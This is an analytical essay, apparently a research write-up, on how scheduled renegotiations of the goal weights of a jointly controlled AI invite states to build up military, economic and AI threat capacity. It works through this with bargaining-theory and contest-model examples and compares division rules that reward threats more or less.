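# Building up threats before the goals of a jointly controlled AI are renegotiated

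## How shares in a jointly controlled AI are set and reset

A jointly controlled AI acts for several parties, such as states or companies, under goals they have agreed on. A party's share is the weight its interests have in those goals. The parties may fix the shares permanently, or they may schedule renegotiations, called resets, at which they set new shares. The reset interval, T, is the number of years between resets. Resets let the shares follow changed circumstances, but they also give each party a reason to be strong when a reset arrives, because a party that could do well without the agreement can hold out for a larger share. If every party spends on military, economic or AI strength beforehand, much of that spending cancels out.

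The arrangement is still hypothetical, though researchers have drafted a treaty for an international AI project. The United States and China have so far only talked. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on the subject. In November, the day after meeting Xi Jinping, President Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" for AI, according to jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*. Neither the agreement nor Trump's remark involves a shared system.

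### One machine, several utility functions

The simplest way to make one machine serve two parties, A and B, is to have it maximize a weighted sum of their interests:

$$s_A U_A + s_B U_B, \qquad s_A + s_B = 1$$

Here $U_A$ is A's utility function, which scores every outcome by how good it is for A, and $s_A$ is A's share. The economist John Harsanyi justified this form by showing that if the parties hold the same beliefs about where each policy leads, the Pareto-optimal policies (those where no change would help one party without hurting another) are the ones that maximize such a sum with fixed weights.

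A party's weight does not always equal its share of the goods. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob, each of whom gets 20 units of utility from half the cake and 30 from all of it. As long as Alice's weight lies between one third and two thirds, the robot cuts the cake in half. Above two thirds, it gives Alice everything. A change in weights can therefore have no effect across a wide range, while a small change at the threshold gives one party the whole cake. With other utility functions, the share changes smoothly with the weight. For example, if each party's utility is the logarithm of what it receives, a party with a weight of 0.6 gets exactly 60 percent.

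The paper is mostly of historical interest here. Critch mainly wanted to prevent an AI race. Two nations that cannot agree on what a jointly owned AI should do may each prefer to build their own, and racing leaves both with less time to make their systems safe. So the two researchers looked for a way to make joint ownership more attractive, and they found one in cases where the owners disagree about facts. Suppose Alice is 90 percent sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90 percent sure that it will be green. A robot that always cuts the cake in half gives each of them 20. A robot that gives the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green has an expected value of 27 for each, since each expects a 90 percent chance of getting 30.

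No fixed pair of weights can produce that second policy. Critch and Russell proved that when the parties have different beliefs, an optimal policy must shift the weights as the machine makes observations, in proportion to the probability each party had given to those observations. If the weights start equal, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, which is above the two-thirds line. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, derived the same rule.

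In this result, the weights shift toward the parties whose predictions come true. Once the machine is running, a party's army or its ability to build its own AI has no effect on them. But the theorem holds for any starting weights, so the parties still have to settle those in some other way. It also assumes that they then give up active control of the system. Critch and Russell acknowledged that the scheme depends on the loser of the bet still honoring the contract, and they left for future work the case in which the parties keep some active control. A reset is one such case, and in a reset the parties' power affects the weights again.

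### Outside options and division rules

At a reset, no party has reason to accept less than it could get without a deal. That amount is its outside option, and the list of all parties' outside options is the threat point, the baseline for any bargain. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) uses the term "disagreement alternative" for the same idea. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates game theory into the language of reinforcement learning, describes the threat point as a set of fallbacks that a designer must specify but usually leaves implicit. That omission could cause problems for a shared AI. If the agreement doesn't specify who keeps the chips and the trained model after a collapse, the outside options depend on who can seize them.

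A division rule sets each party's share based on outside options and other facts. One rule ignores outside options and gives each party a fixed share. Another gives each party its outside option plus an equal part of the surplus, which is the value the agreement adds over what the parties could get separately. Many rules fall between these two, and the power weight, w, measures how much of a new share depends on current outside options. The rest of the share is fixed or carried over from before.

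### A prize of 100

Suppose the AI's services are worth 100 in total, a share of one half is worth 50, and A and B each have an outside option of 30. Agreement then adds a surplus of 40. If they split it equally, each gets 30 + 20 = 50. A collapse would destroy 40 of the 100, so the breakdown loss, d, the fraction of the joint value that disappears if the agreement fails, is 0.4. Writing $o_A$ and $o_B$ for the outside options, A receives

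$$o_A + \frac{100 - o_A - o_B}{2} = 50 + \frac{o_A - o_B}{2}$$

The split depends only on the difference between A's and B's fallback options. If A raises its own from 30 to 40, it gets 55. If A instead pushes B's down from 30 to 20, the surplus grows to 50 and A gets 30 + 25, also 55. Either way, a change of 10 means A gains 5 and B loses 5. Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, point out that all the well-known bargaining solutions give this half-for-one effect when the bargainers are risk-neutral, though most people in their experiment responded less strongly.

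Now put a price on strength, and let each party buy a rise of 10 in its own outside option for 4. What each has left after paying for it is this:

| | B does not spend | B spends 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A does not spend | A 50, B 50 | A 45, B 51 |
| A spends 4 | A 51, B 45 | A 46, B 46 |

A and B are each better off by 1 if they spend, whatever the other does. So both spend, the split stays at 50–50, and 8 of the 100 is lost. The fraction of the prize lost, here 8 percent, is the dissipation. The incentive to spend disappears only when raising an outside option by 10 requires spending 5 or more, or when the division rule gives outside options less weight. If only a part w of the new share depends on outside options and the rest stays fixed at one half, a rise of 10 gains 5w, so spending 4 is worthwhile only if w is above 0.8.

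Both parties would gain 4 from a binding promise not to spend. Skaperdas (2006), in *Bargaining Versus Fighting*, assumes that contracts on the level of arms cannot be enforced. In his model, the two sides choose how much to arm, then decide whether to fight or talk, and then divide the prize. How much they spend in such models depends on a contest success function, a formula that turns each side's arming into its chance of winning, and on the function's decisiveness, m, which is how strongly a lead in arming raises that chance.

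The more parties there are, the more each is tempted to build up its own strength. If three parties split the surplus equally, a party gains 6.7 by raising the value of its own fallback option by 10, and 3.3 by lowering one rival's by 10. With five parties, these gains are 8 and 2.

A serious objection to splitting the surplus equally is that threats to leave are often empty. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, gives the example of a house that the seller values at £50,000 and the buyer at £70,000. Two equally patient bargainers settle on £60,000. A firm offer of £59,000 from somebody else doesn't change the price, because the seller would do worse by taking it, but an offer of £65,000 raises the price to £65,000. Economists call this the outside option principle, and its prediction did well when Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested it in *An Outside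 Option Experiment*. Applied to the prize of 100, the principle implies that A gains nothing by raising its outside option from 30 to 40. Only an option above 50 would change the split, so A would benefit only from a very large build-up.

But the principle assumes that talks end only when somebody chooses to walk out. Muthoo shows that if talks may also break down for reasons outside anyone's control, what each party would get after a breakdown counts in full, and the parties bargain only over what is left. Each party's "inside option", which is what it receives while the talks continue, also matters. A reset between rival states seems likely to meet both conditions, because accidents and domestic politics can end the talks, and each side has to get through months of deadlock. The half-for-one effect therefore looks like a fair first approximation, but a reset in which breakdown is very unlikely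 could lead to much less spending.

### Four kinds of threat capacity

Threat capacity is any means a party has of improving its own outside option or worsening another party's. Arming is spending on threat capacity, whether or not the money buys weapons. For a shared AI, there are roughly four kinds of threat capacity.

A state with enough military force to seize the data centers that run the joint AI would keep more if joint control collapsed, and the other states would keep less.

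Economic leverage is the ability to reduce one's own losses from a breakdown in negotiations or increase the other side's. Muthoo cites the British Coal Board under Margaret Thatcher, which built up a year's worth of coal before it faced the miners' union, as an example of reducing one's own losses from holding out. More recently, in October 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, the metals in strong magnets and much military equipment. Baskaran (2025), in *China's New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, judged that this strengthened China's bargaining position before a meeting between Trump and Xi. China suspended implementing control measures that same year, according to China Money Network's *China Tightens Control Over Rare Earth Industry, US Envoy Warns* (2026).

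A separate AI program is the most direct kind of threat, since a party would fall back on it if the agreement ended. Critch and Russell had this alternative in mind when they worried about a race. A party with its own chips, staff and half-trained model loses less if the agreement ends, and it can say so when renegotiating.

The last kind is denial of inputs, which affects only the other side's outside option. On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce Department moved to restrict sales of AI chips to outside data centers in countries under arms embargo and to require licenses for five more countries (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). The rule came in the week of Trump's visit to China, and officials were preparing for a Chinese response (Hindustan Times, *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*, 2026). China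 had used the same tool in June, when it put export controls on ten American firms in response to a Pentagon blacklist (Kok, *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in ‘calibrated’ response*, 2026). *Recursive Self-Denial* (Rhodium Group, December 2026) describes the United States as choosing between using such controls in deals with China and enforcing them firmly. Either choice would weaken China's outside option for as long as the controls lasted.

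None of these governments was preparing to renegotiate the goals of a shared AI, and each had other reasons for what it did. The cases show that governments have these tools and use them around summits, but they are weak evidence about how much a scheduled reset would increase their use.

The kinds also differ in how they affect the agreement itself. Suppose both parties in the example build separate AI programs until their outside options reach 50. The split is still 50–50, but there is no surplus left and neither has much reason to stay. Muthoo makes a similar point about spouses, who may end up making divorce attractive to both if they improve their prospects outside the marriage to get a better deal within it. Under mutual denial, if each side pushes the other's outside option down to 20, leaving becomes less tempting, but a collapse destroys 60 instead of 40.

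### What counts as waste

Some of this spending also produces other benefits. Real spending rarely divides as cleanly as it does in Skaperdas's model, where each side splits a fixed stock of resources between arming and production, and whatever goes to arms produces nothing. A national computing cluster, for example, improves its owner's position at the next reset and can also run medical research in the meantime. Muthoo gives a similar example, in which paid work for married women raises the household's income and also gives them more bargaining power within the marriage.

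A workable measure of arming for the reset is how much more a party spends than it would if its share could not change. The waste is that extra spending minus the value of any use that comes of it. Stockpiled coal can still be burned, so most of the loss there is the cost of storage. A second cluster that sits idle as insurance is almost entirely wasted. If 3 of the 4 that each party spends in the example came back as useful services, the total waste would fall from 8 to 2. But each party's net cost would then be only 1, and it would probably want to buy more. Denial is harder to defend as useful spending, because when chip sales are blocked, the seller loses revenue and the buyer loses the use of the chips from the first day.

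Revising the shares can prevent a breakdown, and this benefit has to be weighed against the waste. Suppose the shares are frozen at one half, and over the years A's outside option grows to 55 while B's shrinks to 5. A now does better by leaving, and if it leaves, 40 of the total value of 100 is lost. A reset would have moved the split to 75–25 and kept the agreement alive. The parties could still renegotiate when A is about to leave, but if they expect to do that, the freeze doesn't bind them and they again have an incentive to build up threats.

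In the example, a reset loses 8 for certain and saves 40 if power shifts this far. Leaving fairness aside, revision is therefore worth the arming it invites if the chance of such a shift within one reset interval is above 20 percent.

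## Contest models: how much parties spend before one reset

In the example with a prize of 100, each party could buy one fixed improvement in its outside option for 4. Real parties choose how much to arm, and what they gain depends on how much their rivals arm. Economists study this with contest models, in which every competitor spends money to improve its chance at a prize and nobody gets the money back. The standard version comes from Gordon Tullock, who in 1980 described two people bidding for a political favor. Researchers have since applied it to wars, lawsuits, strikes and, in 2026, the race between AI companies.

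### Tullock's contest

Call the value of the prize V and party i's arming $x_i$, measured in the same units. Among n parties, party i's part of the prize is

$$p_i = \frac{x_i^m}{x_1^m + x_2^m + \dots + x_n^m}$$

This part can be a chance of winning the whole prize or a fraction of it, and a risk-neutral party doesn't care which. The exponent m is the decisiveness, and a higher m means the outcome depends more on spending and less on luck. If A spends twice as much as B, A's part is 59 percent when m is 0.5, 67 percent when m is 1, and 89 percent when m is 3.

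A wants to make $p_A V - x_A$ as large as possible. One more unit of arming raises the value of A's part by $mV p_A(1-p_A)/x_A$. A keeps adding units until that gain has fallen to 1, which is what a unit costs. So A spends

$$x_A = mV\,p_A(1-p_A)$$

Two equal parties each end up with half the prize, so each spends mV/4. With a prize of 100 and m equal to 1, each spends 25 and is left with 25, where it could have had 50. Neither party can do better by changing only its own spending. If A cut its spending to 15, it would get 37.5 and keep 22.5 after subtracting its spending. If A raised it to 35, it would get 58.3 and keep 23.3.

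With n equal parties, each has a part of 1/n, so each spends $mV(n-1)/n^2$ and together they spend $mV(n-1)/n$. For a prize of 100 and m equal to 1:

| Parties | Each spends | Total spent | Left for each | Formula holds up to m = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 | 2 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 | 1.11 |

As the number of parties grows, each spends less, but total spending rises. Alliances counteract this rise. In their survey *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006) found that competitors who form stable groups usually waste less than those who all fight for themselves, even though group members later quarrel over what the group has won.

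The last column of the table shows where the formula stops working. Each party receives V/n on average, and once m is above n/(n−1), the formula has it spending more than that. It would do better to spend nothing. For two parties and an m of 3, the formula gives a total of 150 for a prize of 100, and the literature on lobbying took the possibility of such overspending seriously for years. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994), in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*, proved that it never happens in equilibrium. When m is above 2, each party chooses its spending at random, so that its rival can't predict it, and on average the two together spend no more than the prize. If they can spend any amount, and not just whole dollars, they use up all of it on average. (People in laboratories are less careful.)

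Tullock's formula also rules out peace from the start. If B has no arms at all, the smallest force wins A everything, so somebody always arms. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, called this a crucial flaw and put forward an alternative, in which the outcome depends on the difference between the two efforts and not on their ratio:

$$p_A = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(x_A-x_B)}}$$

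Here k plays the role of m. If k is 0.04, a lead of 10 raises A's chance of winning from 50 to 60 percent. When neither party is armed, A's first unit of arming raises its expected winnings by kV/4, so with a prize V of 100, both parties stay unarmed as long as k is at most 0.04. One party may also spend nothing while the other arms. In Hirshleifer's example, A values the prize at 400 and B values it at 100. A then spends 66 and B spends nothing, but B still has about a 7 percent chance of winning. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also uses this kind of function to model two countries that choose between racing to superintelligence and a moratorium.

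Hirshleifer expected the ratio form to fit fights on an open battlefield with full information, and the difference form to fit fights in which the loser can retreat or hide and the winner tires. A struggle over data centers and supply chains seems closer to the second kind. If so, a reset with small stakes might lead to no arming, whereas under Tullock's ratio form even a trivial prize leads to some.

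Parties can also arm for a reset in several ways, which a single number x doesn't capture. Hausken (2016) studied contests in which each party can make several kinds of effort that add up. In the case with an exact solution, having more kinds to choose from lowered dissipation, because the parties shifted to the most cost-effective ones. Earlier work, in which the efforts multiplied one another, had suggested the opposite. Whether an army and a separate AI program add up or multiply is an open question, though a program that nobody can defend is probably not much of a threat.

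### Settling without a fight

So far, the parties actually compete for the prize. At a reset they expect to reach a deal, and the contest only determines their outside options. Suppose that if the talks collapse, the parties fight over the AI, the fight destroys a fraction d of its value, and the winner takes the rest. A's outside option is then $(1-d)p_A V$. The surplus from agreeing is dV, and if the parties split it equally, A receives

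$$(1-d)\,p_A V + \frac{dV}{2}$$

Arming affects only the first term, so each unit brings in 1−d times as much as before, and two equal parties each spend (1−d)mV/4. If d is 0.4 and m is 1, each spends 15 when the prize is 100. Their outside options are 30 each, as in the earlier example. They split the prize 50–50, which leaves each party with 35 after subtracting what it spent on arms.

The parties in this model never fight, but they still lose 30 of the 100 by arming. Neither gains by staying unarmed. If B spends 15 and A spends nothing, A would lose any fight, so it can claim only half the surplus, which is 20. If A matches B's spending, it ends up with 35. If neither party is armed, A can raise its take from 50 to 80 with a token force. A ban on arming would leave each with 50, but here too nobody can enforce one. After the deal, the arms also deter each side from breaking it.

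All of the saving compared with an open fight comes from splitting the surplus equally. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that if the parties divide everything in proportion to their chances of winning, they arm exactly as much as they would for a war. *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict* (Chang and Luo, 2017) derives conditions under which two sides prefer to fight because settling under the threat of conflict takes too many resources, although both would do best with no arms at all.

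The formula implies that the parties arm less when a collapse would destroy more. Each spends 2.5 when d is 0.9 and 22.5 when d is 0.1. The model treats d as fixed, but some kinds of arming change it. Separate AI programs on both sides lower d, which makes every other kind of threat more useful in the negotiation. Cutting off each other's chips raises d and makes further arming less rewarding.

If the loss is 30, a reset is worth having only when the chance of a large shift in power is above 75 percent, compared with 20 percent if the loss is 8. A loss of 8 corresponds to an m of about 0.27, and a loss of 30 to an m of 1. Neither value has much empirical support, since Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimate of a contest success function when they wrote their survey. Most applied work sets m to 1 because the algebra is easy.

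The figure of 15 also assumes that the parties start with nothing. States already have armies, chips and AI companies, which they would keep even if their shares could never change. Any of these that would be useful in a breakdown count toward the 15. If each party already has 10, the reset leads each to add 5, and if each has 15 or more, neither adds anything. Existing strength could therefore make the problem much smaller for two great powers with a modest joint project. It helps less if the shared AI is worth a large part of both economies, since the 15 is a percentage of the prize, or if existing forces are useless for seizing or replacing an AI system.

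### When arming shrinks the prize

In Tullock's model, the prize has a fixed size, and the money for arming doesn't come out of it. But the parties to a shared AI would also have to supply it with chips, electricity and staff, and whatever A puts into its own rival program can't go into the joint one. Jack Hirshleifer and later Stergios Skaperdas developed the model usually called "guns versus butter" for this kind of situation.

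Each of two parties has resources R and turns each unit into either arms or useful output. They put all the output into a common pool and compete for it with Tullock's formula. An extra unit of arms gets A a larger part of the pool but makes the pool smaller by one unit. Of that missing unit, A would have received only half. When both parties have balanced gain against cost, each spends

$$x = \frac{m}{m+1}R$$

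When m is 1, the guns-versus-butter parties spend half of their resources on arms. If each starts with 50, each puts 25 into arms, the pool shrinks from 100 to 50, and each gets 25. Competitors for a fixed prize happen to spend the same fraction, half of the prize's value between them. When m is 2, they spend its full value, while the guns-versus-butter parties spend only two thirds of their resources, because arming shrinks the pool they are competing for.

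Peaceful settlement reduces spending less in this version. If a breakdown destroys 40 percent of the pool and the parties split the surplus equally, 1−d enters in the same place as before, and each party spends 0.6/1.6 of its resources. That is 37.5 percent, or 18.75 out of 50, compared with 15 for the fixed prize. Spending is higher because a party that arms for a fixed prize loses everything it spends, while here the other party bears half of that loss through the smaller pool.

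These are upper-end figures because the model has the parties compete for everything they produce, while a shared AI would control only part of two economies. If a tenth of each party's output goes into the common pool and the rest is safe, the same calculation with m equal to 1 and no settlement gives spending of 5 percent of resources, which is still half of the part at risk.

### Unequal parties

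In the guns-versus-butter model, a rich party often doesn't arm more than a poor one, so it doesn't grow richer still at each reset. Suppose A has resources of 140 and B has 60, with m equal to 1. Both put 50 into arms, which is five sixths of B's resources and a little over a third of A's. The pool is then 100, and each gets 50, even though A started with more than twice as much. They stop arming at the same point because a unit of output adds equally to the pool whoever makes it, so both face the same trade-off.

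*The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) gave this pattern its name. Poorer contenders rationally fight harder, and the richer side gains ground only when conflict is decisive enough. The algebra in Garfinkel and Skaperdas shows that the poorer party can keep up as long as its resources are more than m/(m+2) of the richer party's, which is a third when m is 1 and three fifths when m is 3. Below that, it puts everything into arms and still falls behind. The result also depends on both parties being neutral about risk and on their contributions not complementing each other. If either condition fails, the richer party tends to have more power.

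In the same model, being more productive puts a party at a disadvantage. If A is four times as good as B at making useful output but no better at making arms, A gives up more useful output by arming. When m is 1, A arms half as much as B and gets only a third of the pool. This part of the paradox probably does not carry over to a shared AI, because the engineers who make a country good at building useful AI also make it good at building a rival system to fall back on.

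An AI leader is better described as a party that can arm more cheaply. Take the fixed prize with settlement again, and let A pay half as much as B for each unit of strength. By the formula $x_A = mVp_A(1-p_A)$, multiplied by 1−d, both parties still spend the same amount, but A gets twice as much strength for it and so has a two-thirds chance of winning a fight. A receives 60 and B 40, and each spends 13.3, so the total waste falls from 30 to 26.7. Greater inequality lowers the waste further, because $p_A(1-p_A)$ is largest when the parties are equal.

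That saving may come with a higher risk of breakdown. In *Bargaining and Conflict with Up-Front Investments*, Schaller and Skaperdas (2019) modeled two sides that first visibly invest in strength, then either bargain or fight at additional cost. The more unequal the sides were, the less they invested in total. But if the gap was large enough and early investments mattered enough, the stronger side preferred to commit to fighting from the beginning. Its chance of winning was higher than the share it would get from an even split of the surplus, and it could also invest less beforehand. Both sides knew everything about each other, so misjudgment did not cause this preference. When the weaker side could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the stronger side almost always preferred conflict.

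This means the parties sharing the AI could spend little preparing for a lopsided reset but find it hard to complete. How likely this is depends on d. In the example above, A would expect 40 from a fight, well below the 60 it gets by agreeing.

### Arming that partly pays for itself

At least in the simplest case of the contest model, building a separate AI program wastes no less than parking a tank near a data center, even though the program can earn money and the tank produces nothing.

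Let b be the fraction of each unit of arming that comes back to its owner as something useful. The net cost of a unit is then 1−b, and each of two equal parties keeps adding units until the gain has fallen to that level. Each builds up

$$x = \frac{(1-d)\,mV}{4(1-b)}$$

Multiplying this by the net cost per unit, 1−b, cancels the b and gives a net waste of (1−d)mV/4 each, the same as for arms with no other use. In an open contest with no settlement, the net waste stays at mV/4 each.

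With the numbers used so far, each party spends 15 if it recovers none of its spending, 30 if it recovers half, and 60 if it recovers three quarters. If it recovers nine tenths, it spends 150, which is more than the prize is worth. Its net loss is 15 in every case. Useful by-products reduced the waste in the earlier example only because each party could buy a single improvement. Parties that are free to buy more will do so until the whole saving is gone. The same arithmetic applies to anything that makes arming cheaper. If the price of chips halves, the parties buy twice as many and spend as much as before.

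The result assumes that b stays constant as the program grows. In practice, the first cluster of chips can be put to better use than the tenth. The build-up is then smaller, and some of the saving remains. For example, if the net cost of an extra unit rises in proportion to the size of the program, the waste is half of what the formula gives. So dual-use spending is probably somewhat less wasteful than spending on idle weapons, but by less than one would expect from the value of its by-products.

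The build-up itself does grow, and so does any danger that depends on its size. For AI, this could matter more than the money. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, modeled two competitors whose progress raises the risk of a disaster that would permanently end the profits of both. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, put numbers on a similar situation, in which three AI labs compete for a commercial prize while they move from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In this model, labs that race get there in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while labs that follow a common rule chosen for their joint benefit take 69 months with a 4 percent chance.

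The labs in Gan's model take the danger into account because a catastrophe would destroy what they own too. But each counts only its own share of the loss, and a faster lab is also more likely to win the prize. When Gan removed the competition for the prize and left the other motive in place, more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe risk closed, or 69 percent in a version where racing carries a 25 percent risk. Averaged over the order in which the two motives are removed, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the gap in the first version and 44 percent in the second. The inputs come from a scenario, not measurement, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research. Still, the calculation is a reason to think that a prize for being ahead can drive much of the speed even when everyone shares the danger. A scheduled reset would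 add such a prize for states.

### Risk, secrecy and misjudged strength

The formulas above assume that the parties are risk-neutral, can see what each other has built, and agree on who would win.

Dropping the assumption that the parties are risk-neutral mostly favors settlement. A deal avoids the gamble of a fight, so cautious leaders accept a wider range of deals. The effect on arming is less clear. Caution makes a fight worth less to both sides, but it may also lead a cautious party to concede more to avoid one, and its rival could then gain by looking stronger.

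AI capabilities are harder to see than armies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes a delay before rivals can observe an AI company's internal capabilities, because companies use systems privately before they release them. A hidden program doesn't affect the bargain, because the other side can't respond to what it doesn't know about. Its owner can either reveal the program shortly before the reset or risk a breakdown by holding out for more.

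Secrecy also makes it harder to stop building. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm advances until it decides to stop for good. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop by a definite point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If the news takes time to arrive, they may go past that point, by an amount that grows at most in proportion to the average delay. If detection is very slow, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. But faster detection doesn't always help, because firms that only partly trust each other may then each wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping themselves.

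Disagreement about strength can prevent a deal altogether. Skaperdas lists it among the main causes of war, whether it comes from missing information or from different starting beliefs that the sides can't easily talk each other out of. Each side also has a motive to exaggerate its strength. How much the parties can disagree and still reach a deal depends on d. If a breakdown destroys 40 of the 100, the winner of a fight gets 60. Two parties that each think they have a two-thirds chance of winning expect 40 each, so a deal can still satisfy both. A deal becomes impossible once each puts its chance above 83 percent. If each has built its own AI program and a breakdown would destroy only 10, that threshold falls to 56 percent.

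## Division rules that reward threats more or less

In the contest models, each party at a reset received its outside option plus half of the surplus. If the parties instead agreed on a division rule that gave threats less weight, they would have less reason to arm.

In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended his theory of bargaining to situations in which the parties choose their threats. Each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. These two commitments determine the threat point from which the parties bargain. Nash had already derived the solution in two ways in a 1950 version for the RAND Corporation, from axioms that allow only one outcome and from a model of the negotiation.

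Suppose A and B are dividing the prize of 100, with outside options of 30 each, and either can sabotage the other if the talks fail. The saboteur then loses 5 and the victim loses 20. If only A threatens this, the threat point moves to 25 for A and 10 for B, and A gets 57.5 when they split the surplus equally. A gains 7.5 by making the threat, even though carrying it out would hurt A. B has the same reason to threaten, and once both do, the split returns to 50–50.

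Threats waste nothing in Nash's game, because they cost nothing to make and the parties always reach a deal. But a state can't credibly threaten to sabotage a data center unless it has the means to do so, and it has to pay for those means before the talks begin.

### Arming first, dividing afterwards

*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) added that cost. In its model, two parties dispute a piece of land. Each also has some secure land and a stock of labor, which it splits between making weapons and producing goods. They first choose how many weapons to make. If they then fight, the winner takes all the disputed land. If they settle, they divide it by a rule that both expected from the start. Each extra acre adds less to output than the one before, so both would rather have half the disputed land for certain than an even chance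 of all of it.

Economists usually can't say that one bargaining rule is better than another for everybody, because when the total is fixed, one side's gain from a change of rule is the other's loss. Here the total depends on how much labor goes into weapons, so a rule that discourages arming can leave both sides better off.

The three rules they compared use two figures for each party. One is its outside option, $o_A$ for party A, which here is what A expects from a fight. The other is its ideal payoff, $z_A$, which is what A would get if it could push B down to the least B would accept. If $y_A$ is what A receives in the deal, the rules are:

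- Split the surplus: both parties gain equally over their outside options, so $y_A - o_A = y_B - o_B$.
- Equal sacrifice: both parties fall equally short of their ideals, so $z_A - y_A = z_B - y_B$.
- Kalai–Smorodinsky, after the two economists who proposed it: each party gets the same fraction of the gain it could ideally have had, so $(y_A - o_A)/(z_A - o_A) = (y_B - o_B)/(z_B - o_B)$.

Anbarci and colleagues proved that two equal parties arm most when they split the surplus, less under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, and least under equal sacrifice. Each party gets half the land under every rule, so the rule with the least arming is best for both.

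A simplified numerical example shows why. Suppose a fraction $s$ of the AI is worth $100\sqrt{s}$ to the party that holds it, so the whole is worth 100, half 71 and a quarter 50. If the talks fail, the parties fight for the whole AI, and the fight destroys nothing. At even odds, each expects 50 from a fight, so each would accept a quarter of the AI instead. Each party's ideal is therefore three quarters, which is worth 87.

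If A arms until its chance of winning is 60 percent, the outside options become 60 for A and 40 for B. Splitting the surplus keeps this gap of 20 in the deal, so A gets 80 and B gets 60. The ideal payoffs differ by less. B would now accept 16 percent of the AI, so the most A can hope for rises from 75 to 84 percent. That adds only 5 to A's ideal payoff, because A would already have most of the AI. B's ideal payoff falls by 7, which makes the gap between the ideals 12. Equal sacrifice keeps this smaller gap in the deal, so arming changes the shares less than it does when the surplus is split.

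If each party can choose any level of arming, and decisiveness m is 1, the results are as follows:

| Rule | A's share if its chance of winning is 60% | Each party's arming when both choose freely | Left for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the surplus | 64% | 25 | 46 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 61% | 19 | 52 |
| Equal sacrifice | 58% | 14 | 56 |

The equal sacrifice rule still rewards building up threats, because a party's ideal outcome depends on how little its rival would accept. But it reduces spending on threats by more than 40%.

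The ranking can fail when the parties are unequal. Changing the rule then also changes the parties' shares, and a party whose share shrinks may lose more than it saves on weapons. Anbarci and colleagues couldn't solve this case with algebra, so they ran numerical examples. Sometimes no rule was best for both parties, but only when the parties differed substantially. Neither splitting the surplus nor Kalai–Smorodinsky was ever best for both. Equal sacrifice also loses its clear advantage when unequal parties dispute something that matters little to them.

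The ranking depends on diminishing returns, which is a more serious limitation for a shared AI. If the parties can divide the prize of 100 in any proportion without changing its total value, A's ideal is $100 - o_B$ and B's is $100 - o_A$. The gap between the ideals equals the gap between the outside options, so equal sacrifice gives the same result as splitting the surplus. Each party's ideal gain is the entire surplus, so Kalai–Smorodinsky gives that result too. Because all three rules produce the same split, the parties arm by the same amount under each.

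The choice of rule therefore matters only if the second half of the AI is worth less to a party than the first. That seems plausible, and it was true of the cake in Critch and Russell's example, where half the cake was worth two thirds as much as the whole. But if the parties can buy shares from each other with money, and value each extra dollar equally, the advantage of equal sacrifice disappears.

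Governments rarely name a bargaining rule, so Anbarci and colleagues looked for an equivalent in diplomatic norms. They quoted a 1998 statement by Boris Yeltsin and Slobodan Milošević that threats of force only complicate problems, and observed that leaders often say such things while everybody arms. They argue that these statements help maintain a norm against threats, and that a norm that makes settlements less sensitive to weapons saves money even if the weapons remain. The model shows that such a norm would help if both sides expected the other to follow it, but doesn't explain why a well-armed party would do so.

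### When the parties also trade

Parties that share an AI may also trade with each other, and a fight would end that trade. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2018), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, added trade to the model. Two equal countries put part of their resources into weapons and dispute the rest. If they settle, each uses its share of the disputed resources to make a different good, and they trade. If they fight, the winner gets everything but has nobody to trade with.

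The gains from trade depend on how easily one good can replace the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A low σ means the goods are hard to substitute and trade is valuable. When σ is 2, a country does as well with half the resource and a trading partner as with all of it and no partner. When σ is below 2, it prefers having half the resource and a partner.

The two economists compared splitting the surplus and equal sacrifice with the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains over their outside options. Their model implies that each country puts these percentages of its resources into weapons:

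| | War | Split the surplus | Nash bargaining | Equal sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate gains from trade (σ = 3) | 50 | 41 | 37 | 31 |
| Large gains from trade (σ = 2) | 50 | 33 or 0 | 20 | 0 |

When gains from trade are large, countries don't arm under the equal sacrifice rule. Each country's ideal division then leaves its partner a substantial part of the resource, because a poor partner is bad to trade with. That ideal doesn't depend on how weak the partner is, so weapons don't change it.

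Splitting the surplus can also support unarmed peace, but less reliably. When σ is between 1.5 and 2, there are two equilibria. In one, neither country has weapons and neither wants to build any, since a small force would win a country nearly the whole resource and ruin the trade. In the other, both are armed and neither wants to disarm. When σ is below 1.5, only the armed equilibrium remains. Under Nash bargaining, the countries always arm.

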